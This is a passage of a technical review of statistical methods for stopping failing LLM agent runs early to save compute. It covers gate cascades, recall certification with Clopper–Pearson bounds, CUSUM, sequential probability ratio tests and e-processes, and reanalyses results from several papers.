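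At best, the cascade loses none of the *n* new successes. A cascade with true recall *p* does this with probability *p<sup>n</sup>*, and setting that equal to 0.05 gives a limit of 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>, the same as for a single gate. However good the detectors are, an operator can therefore certify a recall of at most 97.4% with 114 successes, 98.0% with 149 and 99.0% with 299.

These sample sizes are also minimums, which suffice only if the cascade loses no successes in the sample. If it loses three of 114 successes, its measured recall is 97.4%, but the lower bound falls to 93.3%, so the operator could promise 90% recall but not 95%. Certifying 95% requires a sample of 59 successes if the cascade loses none, 93 if it loses one, 124 if it loses two and 153 if it loses three.

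So a good cascade can easily fail certification. If a cascade truly keeps 97% of successes and is tested against a target of 95% on 114 successes, it can lose at most one of them and still pass. Its chance of passing is about 14%. For an 80% chance, the operator would need about 630 successes (by a normal approximation). At a rate of 114 successes in 160 runs, that means nearly 900 runs, more than the 800 per agent and environment that Ruan and colleagues collected for all purposes.

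An operator whose cascade fails can't simply try the next one on the same sample, because that would bring the selection problem back. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) describes a valid way to test several candidates, each a combination of thresholds, using a correction that limits the chance of accepting even one bad combination. The simplest correction divides the 5% equally among the candidates. With the 4,096 cascades effectively available to Ruan and colleagues, a cascade with no losses would then need 221 successes to certify 95%, instead of 59.

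*Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (2022) sets a threshold for when a language model may skip part of its computation. It tests candidate thresholds in a fixed order, from cautious to lax, and stops at the first that fails, so it doesn't have to divide the 5% among the tests. The order is obvious for a single threshold, but with six gates the operator would have to choose an order beforehand, using other data.

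### Several attempts at one task

Ruan and colleagues call the certificate exact and distribution-free. "Distribution-free" means that the certificate holds whatever the shape of the failure scores' distribution. It still requires the successes to be independent of each other and to come from the same distribution as the runs that the cascade will later monitor.

Their data fit the first assumption poorly because they include several attempts at each task. If a probe gives high failure scores to one kind of recipe, the gate may stop every successful attempt at that task, and those false aborts are closer to a single error than to several independent ones. Splitting the data by task doesn't prevent this, because the successful attempts within each group are still related.

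Miller (2024) makes the same point about repeated answers to one test question in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. If the results within a group agree perfectly, the group counts as one observation. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, accounting for the grouping by passage tripled the standard error.

A formula by the statistician Leslie Kish, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to tests of language models, gives a rough idea of the loss. It divides the number of observations by

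1 + *ρ*(*m* − 1),

where *m* is the average number per group and *ρ* the correlation within a group. A fifth of the TextCraft tasks is 20 tasks, so 114 successes would average 5.7 per task.

| Correlation of false aborts within a task | Effective successes | Highest recall that a cascade with no losses could certify |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 114 | 97.4% |
| 0.1 | 78 | 96.2% |
| 0.3 | 47 | 93.9% |
| 1 | 20 | 86.1% |

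Ruan and colleagues do not report the correlation. It may well be substantial if their probes mostly detect whether a task is hard, since the false aborts would then be concentrated in the few successful attempts at hard tasks. In one of the collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, about 70% of the variation in outcomes was between combinations of task and model rather than between repeated attempts by the same model at the same task. That figure measures variation in success and failure rather than in false aborts, but it is a reason not to assume that the correlation is zero.

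If successes are exchangeable, the quantile gates' recall should average at least 95% over many splits, even if it varies widely between them. For Llama-3.2-3B it averaged 93.3%. Ruan and colleagues attribute this to small calibration samples, but small samples alone should make recall vary around the target without pulling the average below it. Dependence within tasks could explain the shortfall, but so could chance, since there were only 20 splits and all of them reused the same 800 runs.

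Putting an effective sample size into the Clopper–Pearson formula is a rule of thumb and carries no new guarantee. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) notes that Clopper–Pearson intervals assume independent data, and reports finding no ready-made, comparable classical method for grouped results. Standard errors that allow for groups also have a problem, since they are too small when there are few groups, as *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) points out. *GYROval* gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum, and twenty tasks is well short of that.

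A cleaner remedy is to certify on one randomly chosen success per task. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) uses this kind of subsampling for repeated measurements on the same patients. Lee, Barber and Willett's *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) instead extends conformal methods to grouped data, so that the observations no longer all have to be exchangeable with one another.

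If each task contributes one success, the sample sizes above are numbers of tasks. TextCraft has 100 tasks, so even if the agent had solved each one at least once and the operator had kept them all for certification, the limit would be 97.0%.

The guarantee also changes, because every task now counts equally. In the earlier example with two Django tasks, the gate kept every success on the easy task and none on the hard one, so its recall of 90% becomes a per-task average of 50%. An operator who cares about hard tasks may prefer the per-task average, although it makes the target harder to meet.

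### When the agent or the tasks change

No amount of calibration data protects against a change in the agent's tasks. Liang and colleagues set a threshold meant to lose at most 5% of successful runs. With it, their main monitor lost 1.0% of GPT-5.6 Luna's successes on SWE-bench Verified but 27.8% on SWE-bench Pro, much like the version described earlier. Successful runs on Pro were longer, with a median of 16 steps against 13, so each had more chances to cross the threshold. The scores may also have shifted. Liang and colleagues say their calibration gives no guarantee when the tasks change.

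Formal certification has the same weakness. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) certified rules that stop a model's reasoning early and make it answer. Each rule had passed a test that it would lose at most 5% of all questions by stopping early. When the rules were moved to a different benchmark, losses exceeded that limit in 18 of 44 benchmark pairs. Recalibrating on the new benchmark brought losses back within the limit in every pair. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (Lee, Han and Kim, 2026) likewise states that stopping thresholds rarely transfer between models and datasets.

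Recalibrating the threshold can restore recall without restoring the savings. For runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6, Liang and colleagues set a new threshold using that model's own successes but kept the monitor trained on GPT runs. On Verified, the monitor then stopped none of the 425 runs. On Pro, it still lost 8.4% of successes, above the nominal 5%. A new threshold does not change how the monitor ranks runs, and this monitor ranked Claude's runs less well. Ruan and colleagues therefore say that after a shift, an operator must renew the probe, the thresholds and the check on overall recall, all with newly labelled runs. They have not tested whether a cascade works in a new environment without these updates.

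Control runs, which the operator lets finish whatever the gates indicate, can reveal a shift, but only slowly. Confirming a recall of 95% takes at least 59 successful control runs, and 59 are enough only if the gates would have stopped none of them. If the operator exempts a random 5% of runs and the agent succeeds in 70% of those, collecting 59 successes takes about 1,690 runs in total.

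## What the experiments show about cascades and single gates

Ruan and colleagues compared cascades with single gates on the same runs, using the same detectors and the same search. They tested Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Qwen3-1.7B in TextCraft and WebShop, and recorded 800 runs for each of the six pairs of model and environment. An agent had up to 20 rounds in TextCraft and 10 in WebShop, but gates were allowed only at the first six.

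The search chose a setting for each gate of the cascade, but only one round and one setting for the single gate. A third policy used the same setting at every gate. The researchers repeated the whole procedure on 20 random splits of the tasks. These are the average shares of generated tokens that each policy saved at recall targets of 90% and 95%:

| Environment and model | Cascade, 90% | Single gate, 90% | Equal settings, 90% | Cascade ÷ single, 90% | Cascade, 95% | Single gate, 95% | Cascade ÷ single, 95% |
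|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B | 60.2% | 40.1% | 8.3% | 1.5 | 45.0% | 25.8% | 1.7 |
| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-3B | 34.7% | 22.0% | 3.4% | 1.6 | 17.2% | 10.7% | 1.6 |
| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 47.3% | 29.9% | 5.9% | 1.6 | 26.8% | 14.3% | 1.9 |
| WebShop, Qwen-2.5-7B | 35.9% | 19.2% | 0.0% | 1.9 | 20.6% | 8.0% | 2.6 |
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 24.7% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 8.8 | 13.6% | 1.1% | 12.4 |
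| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 54.9% | 8.3% | 0.0% | 6.6 | 41.5% | 3.8% | 10.9 |

The cascade saved more than the single gate in every pair, by a factor of 1.5 to 8.8 at the 90% target. These ratios exaggerate the differences between pairs. The cascade led by 21.9 percentage points for Llama in WebShop, which has the highest ratio, and by 20.1 points for Qwen-2.5-7B in TextCraft, which has the lowest. Only Qwen3-1.7B in WebShop stands out on both measures, with a lead of 46.6 points.

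The savings varied a lot between splits. The standard deviation of the cascade's savings was between 5.7 and 12.2 points at the 90% target, depending on the pair, and between 7.2 and 15.8 points at the 95% target. The 20 splits reuse the same 800 runs, and each test group contains 60% of the tasks, so any two test groups share 60% of their tasks on average. The spread therefore reflects how much the savings depend on how these tasks are divided, and is a poor measure of how much they would change with new tasks. Treating the splits as 20 independent experiments would make the averages look too precise.

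False aborts count in favor of both policies, but this probably matters little in TextCraft. About 114 of the 160 runs in a validation group succeeded, so losing a tenth of the successes means stopping about 7% of all runs by mistake, and successful runs tend to be short. Subtracting the same few points from both policies would slightly increase the cascade's ratio. Correcting for false aborts would reduce the ratio only if the cascade had stopped many more successes than the single gate.

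Ruan and colleagues also ran a smaller evaluation with two models in TextCraft. The cascade saved up to 47.1% of tokens at the 90% target, and its advantage over a single gate was 1.6 to 1.7 times. The amount saved differs from the main results, but the advantage is about the same.

### Where the early signal is strong

In TextCraft, adding later gates saved about 50% more than one gate could alone. This gain may seem large, since the probe for Qwen-2.5-7B already had an AUC of 0.86 at round 1, and a strong early gate can make a late one redundant.

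A gate with an AUC of 0.86 still misses many failures. If the scores of failing and successful runs roughly follow two bell curves of equal width, the gate would catch about 60% of failing runs when it loses 10% of successful ones. A later gate could catch the residual failures, which are the other 40%. In the earlier example of a redundant late gate, the early gate caught 96% of failures at the same loss, which would need an AUC of about 0.98.

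Waiting also reduces the savings only slightly in TextCraft when a failing agent would use all 20 rounds. The agent has 19 rounds left after the first gate and 17 after the third, so if every round used the same number of tokens, stopping it at round 3 would save about a tenth less than stopping it at round 1.

Extra gates seem to stop helping before the sixth. Ruan and colleagues write that at strict recall targets in TextCraft, the search already closed the gates at rounds 5 and 6. Few runs are still going by then, and after round 6 the probes become less accurate again.

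On WebShop with Qwen-2.5-7B, the cascade saved 1.9 times as much as a single gate, similar to the TextCraft pairs. The two very large ratios came from Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-1.7B, the agents whose probes were weak at round 1. This fits the idea that a cascade is most useful when the signal comes late, but those two pairs also had by far the lowest single-gate savings, so the large ratios may be due to a poor baseline.

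### ALFWorld, with fewer successes

As a stress test, Ruan and colleagues ran the two Qwen models in ALFWorld, the simulated household. They took 20 tasks from each of six types and recorded 477 runs per model. Qwen-2.5-7B succeeded in 250 runs and Qwen3-1.7B in 106.

| Model | Recall target | Recall achieved | Cascade saved | Single gate saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 90% | 89.1% | 19.7% | 11.4% |
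| Qwen-2.5-7B | 92% | 90.0% | 18.3% | 7.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 95% | 94.3% | 10.7% | 3.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 97% | 96.9% | 5.5% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90% | 96.0% | 4.3% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 92% | 96.0% | 4.3% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 95% | 97.4% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 97% | 97.4% | 2.4% | 0.0% |

For Qwen-2.5-7B, the cascade saved 1.7 times as much as the single gate at the 90% target, similar to its advantage in the other environments. But the cascade's average recall was below the target in all four rows, so a small part of its savings came from losing more successes than the operator allowed.

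For Qwen3-1.7B, the cascade's advantage nearly disappeared at the 90% target, where it saved 4.3% and the single gate saved 3.7%. The cascade's standard deviation was 8.1 points, almost twice its average saving, so a few splits probably account for most of the saving. On average, the cascade lost 4% of successes, though the target allowed 10%.

Ruan and colleagues see this as the right way for the method to fail, since the cascade does very little when the signal is weak. The shortage of successes may also be a reason, since it leaves a gate only the loosest setting. With about 21 successes in the validation group, losing one changes the measured recall by almost five percentage points. The cascade's results are identical at recall targets of 90% and 92%, and again at 95% and 97%, probably because both targets in each pair allow the same number of losses.

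Llama-3.2-3B succeeded too rarely in ALFWorld to test. Even after the researchers adjusted its format instructions and chose easier tasks, it solved only 10 of 68. An agent that fails this often wastes the most compute, but it also provides the fewest successes for setting the gates.

### The single gate could have waited

Ruan and colleagues attribute the cascade's large lead in WebShop to the late signal, but their search could also have placed the single gate at a late round.

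Their comparison with behavioural features has the same difficulty. At the 95% target, replacing a single gate with a cascade multiplied the behavioural detector's savings by about 3.6 and the activation probe's by about 1.9. They attribute the larger gain to the behavioural signal appearing too late for an early gate to use. But they also write that a single behavioural gate was weak at every round, and that even at its best round it saved less than an activation probe at round 1, so a bad choice of round can't explain the larger gain. Different failures may have become visible at different rounds, or the single gates may have been unable to use their whole budget.

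The WebShop results point to an unused budget. The calculations that follow are not in the paper and use only its published averages.

Stopping a random tenth of runs after round 1 loses about a tenth of the successes, which a 90% recall target allows, and saves a tenth of all the tokens that the agents would have generated after that round. If the first round produces 10% to 20% of the tokens, the saving is 8% to 9% of the total. A single gate that uses its whole budget should save at least this much, because any useful detector is better than a random choice. In WebShop, the single gate saved 2.8% for Llama-3.2-3B and 8.3% for Qwen3-1.7B, so it did much worse than random stopping for Llama and no better for Qwen.

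The result for Qwen3-1.7B is especially strange because its probe had an AUC of 0.896 at round 3. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a gate at that round would catch about 69% of failing runs when it loses 10% of the successes still running. Failing runs must produce at least about half of this agent's tokens, since the cascade saved 54.9%. If 60% of the failing runs' tokens come after round 3, the gate would save about 0.69 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 21%, before counting false aborts. Even if it lost only 5% of successes, it would catch about 55% of failures and save about 17%, which is twice the reported saving.

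### How far ahead a cascade can be

The best single gate should always save at least a sixth as much as a cascade of six gates, if both come from the same search. Let *S* be the compute that the cascade saves, and *S<sub>r</sub>* the compute that gate *r* would save alone with the same threshold. The cascade stops each run at the first gate where the score is too high. That gate would also have stopped the run by itself, at the same moment and with the same saving. Therefore

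*S* ≤ *S*<sub>1</sub> + *S*<sub>2</sub> + … + *S*<sub>6</sub> ≤ 6 × max *S<sub>r</sub>*.

A gate alone also loses no more successes than the whole cascade. So if the cascade meets the recall target, each of its gates would meet it alone, and the single-gate search could have chosen any of them. In the earlier example with gates A and B, the limit is a factor of two, and the cascade saved 1.2 times as much as B alone.

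At the 90% target, two of the six ratios are above six (8.8 and 6.6). At the 95% target, the same two pairs have ratios of 12.4 and 10.9. The clearest case is Llama-3.2-3B in WebShop at a target of 97%, where the cascade saved 12.0% on average. At a ratio of six, the single gate would have saved about 2%, but Ruan and colleagues report 0.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.0 across the 20 splits.

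The limit holds exactly only on the runs used for the search, while the published savings come from test runs. A single gate that looked best during the search could do worse on the test. At the 90% target, this might explain the difference, since the limit requires 4.1% for Llama and the table lists 2.8%. But the cascade's search had many more candidates, so its savings should shrink at least as much on new runs. Chance differences between search and test runs also can't plausibly reduce the single gate's savings to zero in all 20 splits.

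The argument also assumes that a gate's threshold is the same whether or not earlier gates are open. Ruan and colleagues set the threshold using the successes "alive" at that round, which seems to mean all successes that have not yet finished. If they first removed the successes that earlier gates had stopped, the later gates of a cascade could have looser thresholds than any available to a single gate, and the ratio could exceed six.

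Otherwise, the single-gate results in WebShop can't come from the best gate that the described search would find. They look more like those of a gate confined to the first round or two, although Ruan and colleagues say that the search chose the round. The code they have promised to release, or a list of the rounds and settings that each search chose, would settle the question. Until then, the 8.8 is poor evidence of what a cascade adds to a well-placed gate.

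### Caution and coarse settings

Even a correctly searched single gate would have trouble using its whole budget. Ruan and colleagues set thresholds cautiously, so a gate usually keeps more successes than its setting requires, and they allow no setting below 85%. Unlike a single gate, a cascade can make up for this by opening several gates that each lose a few successes.

This caution reduced the savings in TextCraft, where Ruan and colleagues tested a gate fixed at round 1 with a setting of 95%. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the cautious threshold saved 17.4% of tokens. With the same detector, the simpler quantile threshold used nearly all of its budget and saved 24.7%, and its average recall was still above the target. For Llama-3.2-3B, switching to the quantile threshold raised the saving from 10.4% to 20.7%, but recall fell below the target.

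The six settings are also far apart. With 114 recorded successes, a gate at round 1 is allowed to stop ten of them at the 85% setting, five at 90% and one at 95%, and the stricter settings close the gate. On new runs, these gates would lose an average of about 9.6%, 5.2% and 1.7% of successes. To meet a 90% target with the safety margin, a policy must keep at least 92% of the validation successes. A single gate at 85% will often fail this test, while one at 90% uses only about half of the budget. A cascade can have a loss between these two. For instance, one gate at 90% and two at 95% together lose at most about 8.6%.

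Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their settings are coarse and argue that this reduces only savings, not recall. That is a fair defence of the cascade as a safe policy. But coarse settings limit the single gate more, because with this many successes it has 18 usable combinations of round and setting, compared with about 4,000 for the cascade. Finer settings would probably help the single gate more than the cascade.

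A fair comparison would match the two policies on the share of successes they actually lose, and the published targets allow a rough version of this. If the single gate at the 90% target kept about two percentage points more of the successes than the cascade did, it should be compared with the cascade at the 92% target. In TextCraft, the cascade saved 56.6%, 25.8% and 43.3% at that target, in the order of the table above. It would then save 1.4, 1.2 and 1.4 times as much as the single gate, instead of 1.5 to 1.6 times.

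If the single gate kept five points more, it should be compared with the cascade at 95%. The cascade would then be slightly ahead for Qwen-2.5-7B (45.0% against 40.1%) but behind for Llama-3.2-3B (17.2% against 22.0%) and Qwen3-1.7B (26.8% against 29.9%). The gap was probably smaller than five points, because the single gate's search would sometimes have found a looser setting that passed. But the advantage on TextCraft is small enough that which policy does better depends on how much of its budget each one used.

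The recorded scores would allow a much better test with little computation and no new runs. For each round, an operator could try every possible threshold on a single gate, rather than six settings, and plot the savings against the successes lost. The operator should then measure the cascade's lead over the best of those six curves at the same measured recall.

### AgentStop with one check and with many

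*AgentStop* (Pham, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) offers some separate evidence from a different kind of monitor, a detector built to save energy when agents run on a laptop. The detector uses gradient-boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees. Its inputs, for every step so far, are the ten lowest token probabilities, the number of tokens generated and how much the step repeats the previous one. Each step has its own classifier, but the operator picks one step and checks each run only at that step.

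Pham and colleagues tested a single gate at each of the first ten steps in turn. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B solved 94 of 500 issues, and a failed attempt used about twice as much energy as a successful one. The classifier's AUC was between 0.6 and 0.7 over the first ten steps and hardly improved later. A gate at step 5 cut wasted energy by 18% to 19% while losing fewer than 5% of successes. Gates at steps 1 and 2 were no better than simple baselines, which included stopping runs at random.

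A gate at step 5 also worked well on FRAMES, a set of questions that require several documents, where it cut the energy wasted by Qwen3-30B-A3B by over 20%. On the easier SimpleQA questions, a gate at step 3 or 4 cut wasted energy by 25%. Both gates stopped fewer than 5% of the runs that would have succeeded. With the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the classifier was no better than guessing on either set, so no choice of step would have helped.

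These percentages aren't comparable with those of Ruan and colleagues, who count the tokens left unused when a gate stops a good run as savings. When a gate stops a run that would have succeeded, Pham and colleagues count the energy already used as waste. On FRAMES, making the gate at step 4 or 5 stop more runs eventually reduced the savings, because the additional false aborts wasted more energy than the additional correct stops saved. Pham and colleagues also excluded all energy used after step 60 in the coding runs. No run succeeded after that point, so a step limit could have saved that energy without a detector.

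Wang and colleagues later rebuilt AgentStop as a baseline for their own coding monitor, FailFast. They trained it on the same runs as FailFast and extended its checks from the first ten steps to the whole run, which could last 100 steps. They write that this substantially increased the share of failing runs it caught at every false-positive rate they tested, and saved more tokens "in most cases". Catching more failures apparently did not always save more tokens, presumably because the added stops came late. Wang and colleagues give no figures for the version with one check, so the size of the gain is unknown.

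The extended version could check later as well as more often, so the gain cannot be credited to the extra gates alone. A single gate at step 40, which was not an option in the original design, might have captured much of the gain.

Wang and colleagues provide something close to that test. Their Duration control uses only the number of steps so far, so it stops every run still going at a certain step. It is in effect a single late gate with no detector. The table compares it with the extended AgentStop at two limits on the share of successful runs that may be stopped.

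| Agent | Limit on successes stopped | AgentStop, failures caught | AgentStop, tokens saved | Duration, failures caught | Duration, tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5% | 35.1% | 10.2% | 34.7% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 25% | 62.9% | 43.8% | 57.1% | 38.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 5% | 21.0% | 12.5% | 19.8% | 11.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 25% | 54.5% | 37.2% | 50.9% | 33.7% |
| Gemma4-31B | 5% | 23.8% | 10.3% | 20.8% | 10.0% |
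| Gemma4-31B | 25% | 51.5% | 27.5% | 51.5% | 27.5% |

At the 5% limit, the step count saved almost as many tokens as AgentStop for two agents and slightly more for Qwen3.5-9B. At the 25% limit, the two methods had identical results on every measure for Gemma4-31B, which suggests that AgentStop was relying only on run length. For the two Qwen agents at that limit, AgentStop saved between 3.5 and 5.5 percentage points more than the step count.

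One well-placed cutoff could therefore have achieved most of what AgentStop achieved with repeated checks. AgentStop's original gate came too early for these coding agents, because many of their failed runs are easiest to recognise by how long they last.

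## Separate gates compared with a running tally of evidence

A gate in a cascade compares the current score with its threshold and then discards the score. A run that looks slightly bad at every round can therefore pass every gate, even if its scores together leave little doubt that it will fail.

Suppose a detector checks only the latest round and gives a warning in 60% of the rounds of failing runs and 30% of the rounds of successful ones, independently from round to round. If half of all runs fail, one warning means a 67% probability of failure. Separate gates with a threshold of 80% would let a run continue through six warnings in a row, because each gate uses only the latest one. In a running tally, each warning doubles the odds of failure, so after six they are 64 to 1, a probability of 98%.

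Lowering the threshold doesn't solve this, because a gate that stops every run with a warning loses 30% of successes. Counting the warnings over six rounds works much better:

| Rule | Successes lost | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|
| Stop every run with a warning, at one gate | 30% | 60% |
| Stop a random third of the runs with a warning, at one gate | 10% | 20% |
| Stop a run at its fourth warning | 7% | 54% |

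However, the count can't stop a run before round 4, and it makes three quarters of its correct stops at rounds 5 and 6, when there is less compute left to save.

A tally also depends on the warnings being independent. If the detector only recognises hard tasks, a run might get a warning at every round or at none. Six warnings are then no more evidence than one, so the odds of failure are still 2 to 1, and the count stops 30% of successes. Early detectors seem to rely heavily on task difficulty, so this is a serious risk for any tally.

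### Multiplying the evidence

The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, weighs each observation by how much more likely it is in a failing run than in a successful one. The ratio starts at 1, and each observation *x<sub>t</sub>* updates it:

*Λ<sub>t</sub>* = *Λ*<sub>*t*−1</sub> × *p*<sub>fail</sub>(*x<sub>t</sub>*) / *p*<sub>success</sub>(*x<sub>t</sub>*).

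In the example, a warning multiplies the ratio by 0.6/0.3 = 2, and a quiet round multiplies it by 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. The test stops the run if the ratio reaches an upper limit *A* and clears it if the ratio falls to a lower limit *B*. Wald's approximations for the limits are

*A* ≈ (1 − *β*)/*α*  and  *B* ≈ *β*/(1 − *α*),

where *α* is the share of successes that the test may stop and *β* the share of failures that it may clear. With *α* at 10% and *β* at 20%, the limits are 8 and 0.22, so three warnings in a row stop a run and three quiet rounds clear it. Clearing a run saves only the cost of later checks, so it is mainly useful when the monitor is expensive.

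A running tally needs no more observations on average than any other test with the same error rates. This holds only if the operator knows the probability distributions for both failing and successful runs, the observations within a run are independent, and the test can continue until the tally reaches a limit. Each run must also be either failing or successful from beginning to end.

That last assumption suits tasks that are hopeless from the start better than runs that go wrong partway. After ten quiet rounds, the logarithm of the ratio is about −5.6. Each warning adds only 0.69, so the agent would have to trigger nine warnings in a row before the ratio favoured failure.

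### Starting the count again

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, avoids this by never letting the total fall below zero:

*S<sub>t</sub>* = max(0, *S*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + *x<sub>t</sub>* − *κ*).

*x<sub>t</sub>* measures how abnormal the current step is, and the allowance *κ* is slightly above the normal value of *x<sub>t</sub>*. Good steps lower the total, but never below zero, so they can't offset later bad steps. A small, lasting change adds to the total until it crosses the threshold. CUSUM assumes that a run starts out normal, that normal behaviour is stable, and that the change persists once it begins. These assumptions fit the coding runs that Shen and colleagues restarted, in which the agent began with a fair chance of success and then lost it.

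Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, built a monitor around CUSUM that learns only from healthy runs. The basic version describes each step with 43 numbers in three groups, covering the text, the model's uncertainty about its tokens, and the action taken. A small network predicts the next step's numbers, and the prediction error is that step's surprise. Each group has its own CUSUM of surprise, and the largest of the three totals is the run's score. Like Liang and colleagues, Dubey uses the highest score in each calibration run to set one threshold for the whole run, and allows a chosen share of healthy runs, such as 5%, to cross it.

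In simulations, the monitor detected 71% of failures with false alarms on 4.4% of healthy runs. The simulator writes the step data directly, including the signs of failure, and Dubey bases no claims about real use on it. With real agents on a long research task, the monitor detected 57% of injected faults for a Qwen agent and 38% for Gemini 2.5 Flash at the same false-alarm budget. The Gemini runs had a median of four steps left after the fault, compared with eight for Qwen. Among runs with similar time left, the monitor's detection rates for the two agents were almost equal.

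Accumulating evidence also helps more when more steps remain after a fault. Dubey compared the CUSUM monitor with a memoryless detector that measures only how far the current step is from typical healthy steps. Over 1,002 runs with injected faults, the monitor's detection rate was 9 percentage points higher when at most three steps remained after the fault, 14 points higher when four to eight remained, and 40 points higher when nine or more did. On two sets of short runs, a memoryless detector ranked runs better than the monitor, with AUCs of 0.848 and 0.665 against 0.777 and 0.556.

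This comparison does not isolate the effect of memory, because the two detectors also differ in other ways. Dubey attributes most of the monitor's advantage to scoring the three groups separately and taking the largest total, which a detector without memory could also do. The effect of the time remaining is harder to explain without accumulated evidence.

Some signs of failure are strong enough for a separate gate to act on at once, without adding them to a tally meant for weaker signs. Dubey also tested a simple check for tool results that don't match any form the tool can return. It flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs and caught 46% of the runs in which Dubey had corrupted the agent's context. Nearly all of its alarms came within one step of the fault.

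The monitor has done much worse on failures that Dubey did not inject. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues ran the released version on SWE-rebench, where its pooled AUC was 0.44–0.55 through the first 30 steps. Later in the run, pooled AUC rose to 0.58–0.60 and within-task AUC to 0.55–0.57. In Dubey's own tests on AFTraj-2K, an outside collection of agent runs, the monitor had an AUC of 0.745 but detected only 4.8% of failures at the 5% budget. In that collection, 61% of failing runs ended within three steps of the fault, so CUSUM had little time to build up.

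### Counting votes

FailFast, the coding monitor by Wang and colleagues, counts votes instead of adding up scores. A small language model estimates the chance of failure and how many of the issue's tests the code currently passes. A logistic regression combines these estimates with the step number into one failure probability. From step 20 on, each probability above a threshold counts as a vote, and the monitor stops the run after either a set number of votes in total or a set number in a row.

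Counting total votes is like the fourth-warning rule in the example, because a good step never cancels an earlier vote. Counting consecutive votes is closer to a crude CUSUM, because a single good step resets the count to zero. Wang and colleagues searched over combinations of 34 thresholds, up to 12 total votes and up to 8 consecutive votes, and kept the one that caught the most failures within a single false-positive limit for the whole run. They chose it using predictions on the evaluation runs, but a check that used separate runs for selection and evaluation gave nearly identical results.

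At the 5% limit, the published rates for Qwen3.6-27B correspond to these counts over 500 runs:

| Policy | Successes stopped, of 333 | Failures caught, of 167 | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| FailFast | 16 | 51 | 20.4% |
| AgentStop, checking at every step | 16 | 35 | 12.5% |
| Run length alone | 16 | 33 | 11.4% |

FailFast also stops runs earlier. For Qwen3.5-9B, it caught 34.7% of failures, the same share as run length alone, but saved 15.7% of tokens instead of 10.9%.

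These results show that FailFast is a better monitor than AgentStop, but they don't show that voting is the reason. The two use different detectors, and AgentStop's classifiers also use information from all earlier steps. A fairer test would compare FailFast with a version that stops at the first vote, which is a series of gates with a common threshold. The search included that rule, so the data for the comparison already exist.

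The votes are also far from independent. Each score uses the last eight steps, so consecutive scores share seven of them, and one strange step could produce several votes. Voting may therefore work mainly by filtering out brief spikes. Wang and colleagues also tried giving the monitor a summary of the run since its first step. This usually reduced the share of failures it caught. With Qwen3.6-27B at a 15% false-positive limit, for example, the share fell from 58.1% to 55.1%. For this monitor, a longer history seems to have added little beyond the recent steps and the votes.

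### One error limit, however often the operator looks

A tally that can stop a run at every step has many chances to cross its threshold by luck. An e-process keeps the total risk of this under one limit without using a spending function to divide that limit among the checks. It is a running total that starts at 1, never becomes negative, and has an expected value of at most 1 for a successful run, no matter when the operator stops watching.

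The likelihood ratio in the warning example is an e-process. In a successful run, each round multiplies it by 2 with probability 0.3 and by 4/7 with probability 0.7, and the average multiplier is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. The ratio behaves like the wealth of a gambler in a fair game, who is unlikely ever to become very rich. Ville's inequality makes this precise:

Pr(*E<sub>t</sub>* ever reaches 1/*α*) ≤ *α*.

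A monitor that stops runs when the ratio reaches 10 therefore loses at most 10% of successes, however many rounds there are. Because this limit has to hold for runs of any length, the monitor is very cautious on short ones. Over six rounds, it would lose 1.5% of successes and catch 25% of failures, whereas stopping at the fourth warning would lose 7% of successes and catch 54% of failures.

Lee and colleagues use e-processes to decide when a model should stop reasoning about a maths problem. After each chunk of reasoning, their system makes the model give a provisional answer. In the best-performing version, the signal is how long that answer has stayed the same. One e-process collects evidence for accepting the current answer, and another collects evidence for giving up. Both have the form

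*E<sub>t</sub>* = *E*<sub>*t*−1</sub> × (1 + *λ<sub>t</sub>φ<sub>t</sub>*),

where *φ<sub>t</sub>* is the new evidence, between −1 and 1, and *λ<sub>t</sub>* is the gambler's stake, which depends only on earlier evidence. For giving up, *φ<sub>t</sub>* is 1 when the signal falls and −1 when it rises.

The stake starts at zero and can't exceed one half, so the first fall adds nothing and each later one multiplies the total by at most 1.5. A limit of 5% requires a total of 20, which takes at least nine falls in a row (1.5<sup>8</sup> ≈ 26). A cascade with six gates would end before this rule could stop anything.

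Over 12 combinations of models and maths benchmarks, the method reached 57.4% accuracy when it could use at most half of the tokens. A competing method that calibrated its thresholds on 50 examples reached 41.5% with the same signal and 44.1% with its best signal. When the first method could accept answers early but not give up, it still reached 56.7%. Most of the benefit at this budget therefore came from recognising finished work, which a failure gate doesn't do.

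The guarantee is also weaker than a recall target. It limits the chance of abandoning a run when the signal has no tendency to fall. The signal can also fall when a model's confidence in its answer drops for a while before it solves the problem, and the guarantee doesn't cover that run. Lee and colleagues describe the bound as one on the signal and report task accuracy separately.

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, connect the tally to actual outcomes. Their method takes the scores of any existing detector and estimates the likelihood ratio of the whole sequence so far. At each step, a logistic regression uses all the scores up to that point to estimate the probability of success, *g<sub>t</sub>*, and the ratio is

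*M<sub>t</sub>* = (1 − *g<sub>t</sub>*)/*g<sub>t</sub>* × *π*/(1 − *π*),

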